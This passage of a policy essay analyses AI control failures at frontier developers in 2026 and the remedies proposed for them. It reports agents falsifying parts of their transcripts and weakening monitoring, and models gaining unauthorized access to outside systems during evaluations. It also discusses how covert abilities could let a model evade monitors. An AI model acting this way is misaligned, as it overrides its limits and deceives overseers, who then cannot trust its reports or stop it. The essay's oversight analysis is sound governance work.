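Anthropic, which has the highest grades in the *AI Safety Index*, had a gap very similar to OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's did not come from unusual carelessness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. All four evaluations came from the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. As is standard in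 such tests, they ran without the cyber safeguards of released models.

Anthropic announced three of the cases on July 30, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. That search missed the fourth case, which dated from January and came to light in August while the company was gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 percent, more closely. The company found no other cases as serious.

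thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the company noticed nothing until the events at OpenAI prompted it to look. The rate of sampling helps to explain this. According to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the incidents all fell in activity of which Anthropic's monitoring sampled only 0.2 percent. At that rate, the company would have reviewed about 280 of the 141,000 transcripts. If each of the first three incidents had left one transcript, the chance of picking even one of them would have been about 0.6 percent. On paper this activity had a monitor, and in practice it had almost none.

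The large search in August also bears on cost. Anthropic ran hundreds of millions of transcripts through a cheap screen within weeks, once it had a reason to. Searching for web addresses is much easier than judging whether an agent is misaligned, but it would have been enough to show that agents that were supposed to be offline were online.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable," Fortune and The Business Times reported in October 2026. The tip did little harm because the police had marked it as spam, but Anthropic would probably have been slow to discover a harmful act too.

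The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a longer lapse. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations, about 400,000 exchanges a day. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Anthropic fixed the gap and found no misuse, but that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The classifiers guard against people misusing a model, not against a misaligned model, so this is only an analogy to a failure of control. The analogy is close in that Anthropic had built a safeguard and trusted it, but for most of a year did not notice that some of its traffic bypassed it.

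Anthropic still seems to have taken safety seriously. ITmedia reports that in February, months before Anthropic discovered the incidents, it undid three days of training after seeing signs of cheating, and that in April it stopped changes to its training environments for about a month to review them. It found cheating, broken tasks or configuration errors in more than 10 percent of them. Anthropic accepted these delays for the sake of alignment at a time when hardly anyone outside the company would have known if it hadn't.

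The two companies seem to have shared an assumption more than an attitude. Both believed that a test environment was cut off from the outside world, so both monitored it less. Anthropic has since said it should not have relied on a single layer of defense, and OpenAI concluded almost exactly the same thing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

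A less charitable reading is that both companies were racing each other and neither had time to check its sandboxes. Knowing whether anyone had warned them would help decide between the two readings. OpenAI had some warning, given what its own staff saw in May, but it is not known whether Anthropic did. Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside the company had told it that such an incident might happen, according to the office of US Representative Greg Casar, which published his follow-up letter to the company.

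### Why METR still judged the risk to be low

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed two parts of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR doubted the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered AI that does AI research. METR also agreed there that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July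 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR gave a reason for this kind of judgment in the spring, when it concluded that a small rogue deployment could not survive a serious effort to shut it down. On that reasoning, a gap in monitoring can let an agent do damage for days or months, as the summer's incidents confirmed, but people can still stop it once they notice. METR did not mean this reassurance to last long, because it expected such deployments to become much harder to shut down within months.

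Anthropic's argument begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as planning something harmful without mentioning it in their written reasoning. If that is right, even a monitor that reads only part of what a dangerous model does would eventually detect it. thezvi reports that Anthropic acknowledges how much depends on this claim, since many of the report's other claims would fail if it were false.

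The case for low risk could also fail from a single cause. A model with strong covert abilities could use them both to pass its alignment tests and to evade its monitors, however well the company funded both. Small signs of this appeared in July. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale, though OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. In October 2026, OpenAI agents weakened some of the company's monitoring, so the model, rather than the organization, linked the alignment failure to the monitoring failure.

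## What can keep control working when the developer is careless?

A remedy for neglect helps little if the same neglect can disable it, so one test is whether its money, authority and information come from the leaders whose neglect it is meant to offset. Suppose a company sets up a team to check its monitors. If the chief executive sets the team's budget, the team may shrink along with the monitoring. If the team can only make recommendations, a rushed manager can ignore them. And if it hears about the monitors only from the people who run them, it may never learn of gaps in the monitoring.

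No remedy passes this test completely, since even a government inspector needs the company's records. But some come much closer than others.

### Checks inside the company

A company can start by having its safety staff report to someone other than the head of the product they are checking. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues that companies also need a team that examines whether their risk management works and reports to the board of directors instead of to executives. In June 2026, such a team at OpenAI could have asked which evaluations were running without a reasoning monitor, something that may not have been anyone's job to know.

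Internal auditors get their authority from the board, and also their funding if the board sets their budget. They can also investigate for themselves. But Schuett warns that senior managers may capture the team, and that its value depends on whether its members can recognize bad practices.

A safety team without this protection lasts only as long as executives want it. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated news summary. The other groups may do the work just as well, but nobody outside the company's leadership had to agree to the change.

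The Safety and Security Committee on OpenAI's board can require safety measures "up to and including halting model releases," according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the company's restructuring. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had used its authority to delay some releases. This authority comes from the nonprofit that oversees the company, so executives can't simply overrule the committee.

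The committee's access to information is weaker. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and the committee oversees those decisions, so it depends largely on what the company tells it. In early July, even the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the agents' message board, so the committee probably didn't either. The committee's power over releases also would not have stopped a test of a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

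### Who can stop a run?

The September run in which an agent reached an outside chatbot should have stopped automatically. When it didn't, staff were confused about whether to stop it, as OpenAI admits in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

OpenAI's answer is a system called Control Room. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that number with Control Room before producing any output. When a person or a monitor orders a stop, the job is cut off within 35 seconds. An agent that takes 500 actions an hour would take about five in that time, compared with 1,250 in the two and a half hours OpenAI needed in September.

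*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes two features that should help OpenAI's Control Room survive neglect. First, OpenAI built it into the software that runs the models, because researchers keep changing the code of individual jobs and might break a safeguard placed there. Second, it "fails closed," meaning that if it goes down, every job it covers stops. Even a careless leader would want to keep it running, because an outage halts the company's research, whereas a broken monitor can go unnoticed for months.

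A stop button works only if someone is willing to press it. Executives can raise the threshold for an automatic stop, or make it clear that anyone who wrongly halts a big run will face consequences. A firm rule would help, such as letting any on-call responder stop a run and requiring a senior manager to give written reasons for restarting it. Under that rule, a delayed decision would leave the run stopped, whereas under the on-call advice on June 27, delay left it going.

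OpenAI also requires a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence that an activity is safe enough, for every research job that runs agents. Researchers cannot start without one, which reverses the usual burden of proof. But a company in a hurry can approve weak arguments, and OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its judgments about whether protections are sufficient. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing such work before the final training run, when it is less of a burden. It is also easier to reject a plan before the company has spent money on that run.

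### Outside evaluators with desks in the office

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators could watch models during training, talk to staff, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. They would have much better information than an outside tester who sees only a finished model.

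Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic eventually wants a shared pool or governments to fund this work, and that it was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds.

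More than 100 AI researchers published a letter that day saying that independent evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate, and no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff to use Claude. A harsh report could therefore put more of Accenture's business at risk than the evaluation contract, even if nobody at Anthropic threatened Accenture.

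None of this shows that Accenture will be lenient with Anthropic. It has a reputation to protect, and its specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. But Accenture fails the financial part of the test because of both its fee and its other contracts. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though AFP notes that critics question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

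OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
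| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The four groups are credible and their work is useful. Apollo's terms are better than they might look, because OpenAI cannot remove a finding simply for being unfavorable, and Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. But thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which someone looking for neglect would most want to know.

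The assessors also can't question people as freely as an employee could. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

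Staff may hesitate to talk to assessors anyway. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an employee who knows about a gap in monitoring now has a reason to be wary of telling an assessor.

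Evaluators with limited access can still find serious problems. In their summer audit of OpenAI's monitoring, testers from METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI also had the right to cut sensitive material from the public summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had cut.

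### Finding the cause after an incident

METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, those researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. In the most thorough version, they would retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the misbehavior disappears. All this could take weeks or months.

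The July investigation fell well short of that. The investigators spent six days on site, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports, and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they trusted less than a person's. The investigation did well on financial independence, since Redwood Research says the investigators took no payment from OpenAI.

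Even METR's full proposal concentrates on why a model misbehaved and whether the developer's remedies would work. An investigator following it might explain every step of a break-in without asking who set the monitoring budget. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) likewise sorts causes into the system's design, its circumstances and the agent's own errors. It also cites a standard aviation scheme for classifying accidents, which includes supervision and the organization above it. An investigator who added those two levels would ask for budgets, staffing and the history of warnings, which are still missing from the public record of July's events.

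Investigators also need evidence of what happened. Anna August, who audits AI systems, describes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) a university chatbot that had started opening students' personal records without needing to. The engineers fixed the problem but kept no record of it, because no rule required one. August finds that most organizations she audits have no record of such near misses. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep agents' activity logs and give them to investigators on request.

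### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord that calls for four layers of checks on frontier models: internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

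The companies agreed on dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they will form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

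Each company chooses and pays its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards, so a careless developer could meet every deadline in the accord with a cheap auditor and low standards. The accord may still help at companies with the weakest safety practices. One signatory, SpaceX, owns xAI, which had no public plan for monitoring its internal AI use when the Future of Life Institute graded it. A team that has to report to a board committee would be an improvement.

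Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed on those dates with the companies, has suggested a stronger arrangement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Auditors would report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement, so some of the authority would come from outside the company.

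### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US law on frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. Developers must also regularly summarize their assessments of those risks for the state, and report any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

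New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show they comply with the binding AI Act. The code's reporting deadlines range from two to 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

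These rules now make internal use a legal concern, but none of them sets a minimum share of agent activity that a developer must monitor or a maximum time for answering an alert. Developers largely write their own standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, applies its process to models the company has released and, "in some cases," to internal risks from models that circumvent oversight.

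Incident reporting also depends on monitoring, which a careless developer neglects. Reporting deadlines generally start when a company discovers an incident or learns that its model was involved. Anthropic took months to find its break-ins, and a company with no monitor might never find any. That company would never face a deadline, and its record would look cleaner than a careful competitor's. A rule that requires reporting but not monitoring can therefore reward a developer for failing to monitor.

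August proposes that regulators register frontier models before deployment, set legal deadlines for incident reports and extend independent audits to testing environments. The audits would help most with developer carelessness, since an auditor can find a missing monitor before an incident happens. They would also cover the testing environments where the 2026 failures happened, which an audit of released products would miss.

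The strongest proposal in Congress is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Government evaluators would come closest to passing the test, because neither their pay nor their authority would depend on the company. Their information would depend on how much access the final law gave them. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, and METR expected rogue deployments to become much harder to shut down sooner than that.

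### Making the developer pay for more of the harm

Under the private rule, a developer that bore 5 percent of a $100 billion loss gained only $50 million from a monitor that cost $200 million, so it didn't buy one. Liability raises the developer's share of the loss. Suppose a new law made the developer pay for half of the damage to others, and victims won their cases half the time. Its share would rise to about 29 percent, and the monitor would be worth about $290 million to it.

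Making developers liable for a larger share of the damage from an accident works better on a greedy developer than on a complacent one, because a leader who expects no accident won't worry much about paying for one. Liability changes what leaders have to pay but leaves the decision, and the information behind it, with them. It is also weakest for the largest catastrophes, which no company could pay for.

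California is already trying this under existing law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July break-in, which he called "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. Bonta's claim about culture is an allegation, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over budgets and messages that might confirm or refute it.

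The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total would be $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents Bonta cites as one violation, or about $44 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 automated actions in the Hugging Face attack. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from its risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That could cost OpenAI more than the penalties. The largest effect might come from his request for a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments.

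### A minimum that applies to everyone

A court order against OpenAI would not bind its rivals, so it could leave OpenAI at a disadvantage. A minimum requirement for all developers avoids this. In the earlier example, a monitor cost $20 million and brought a $50 million benefit, but the developer rejected it because installing it would also mean a month's delay and $100 million in lost market opportunities. If the rival has to install the same monitor and loses the same month, neither gains on the other, so the $100 million loss disappears and the monitor is worth buying.

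The two leading developers and Google may set such a minimum themselves. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, they plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. But these three already rank highest on safety, and a standard that the other developers can ignore won't change what they do.

The two-type model shows why it matters who has to comply. Suppose an outside minimum lowers the rate of control failure at neglectful developers from 50 to 20 percent and changes nothing else. Alignment still fails at 100 of the 200 neglectful developers, but control now fails at only 20 of those 100. Adding the two joint failures at careful developers gives 22 in a thousand, so joint failure falls from 5.2 to 2.2 percent. This drop doesn't require neglectful developers to get better at alignment or their leaders to care more.

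The table shows what happens if the minimum works less well or has side effects. Each row after the second is the second row with one change.

| Case | Both safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| No outside minimum | 5.2% |
| Control failure at neglectful developers falls to 20% | 2.2% |
| Half of the neglectful developers comply only on paper | 3.7% |
| Careful developers let their own control slip to the minimum | 2.8% |
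| Neglectful developers give up on alignment, which then always fails | 4.2% |

The last two rows allow for Sagan's warning that people relax when they have an extra safeguard. The minimum still helps in both rows, but the model counts only whether both safeguards fail at a developer, not how many misaligned agents it runs. A company that felt safe enough to run many more of them could undo the gain.

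### Why control is easier to require than alignment

If the minimum instead lowered alignment failure at neglectful developers from 50 to 20 percent, the arithmetic would be the same. But inspectors couldn't measure the reduction with much confidence, since a misaligned model may behave well in a test. They could still check some parts of the work, such as whether a company searches its training tasks for ones that reward cheating.

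Coverage is much easier to check. An inspector could pick 100 jobs at random from a complete list and see whether a monitor had read each one. If monitors had read only 95 percent of all jobs, the chance that they had read all 100 in the sample would be less than 1 percent. Control Room's job numbers could supply such a list at OpenAI. An inspector checking coverage at Anthropic before July would have found that monitoring sampled only 0.2 percent of the activity where its incidents occurred.

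Response times leave a record too. Besides its 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert, OpenAI aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An inspector could simulate a breach at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time the response.

A developer can also replay an old incident through a new monitor, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the expanded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. An outsider should choose the test incidents, since a company can tune its monitor to catch a case it already knows.

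### Box-ticking, and governments in a race

Inspections that check only what is easy to check can miss important weaknesses. A developer could run a weak monitor over all of its activity, answer every staged alert on time and still miss a clever agent. In the earlier version of the model, where the agent chooses when to act and control fails at 90 percent of neglectful developers, full coverage by a bad monitor might barely lower that figure. A useful minimum would therefore include a control evaluation run by outsiders. Such an evaluation is harder to write into a rule than a count of jobs, and few people have the skill to run one.

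A fixed numerical requirement can also discourage companies from doing better than it requires. If the law required a response within an hour, a company that now responds in 20 minutes might cut its night staff to save money.

Inspectors also need a government that wants them to find problems. Governments pass the test as far as company leaders are concerned, but they are racing other countries. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland (2026) describes the White House accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. Kupor says the aim is "to make sure that we continue to win," and warns that slowing down would not stop other countries. An official who believes this has much the same reason to set a low minimum standard as a developer has to cut its monitoring when a rival is close behind.

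State governments may feel less of that pressure, as California's lawsuit suggests. But a US minimum, whether state or federal, would have little power over how Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral run agents internally. Those are four of the five lowest-ranked companies in the *AI Safety Index*.
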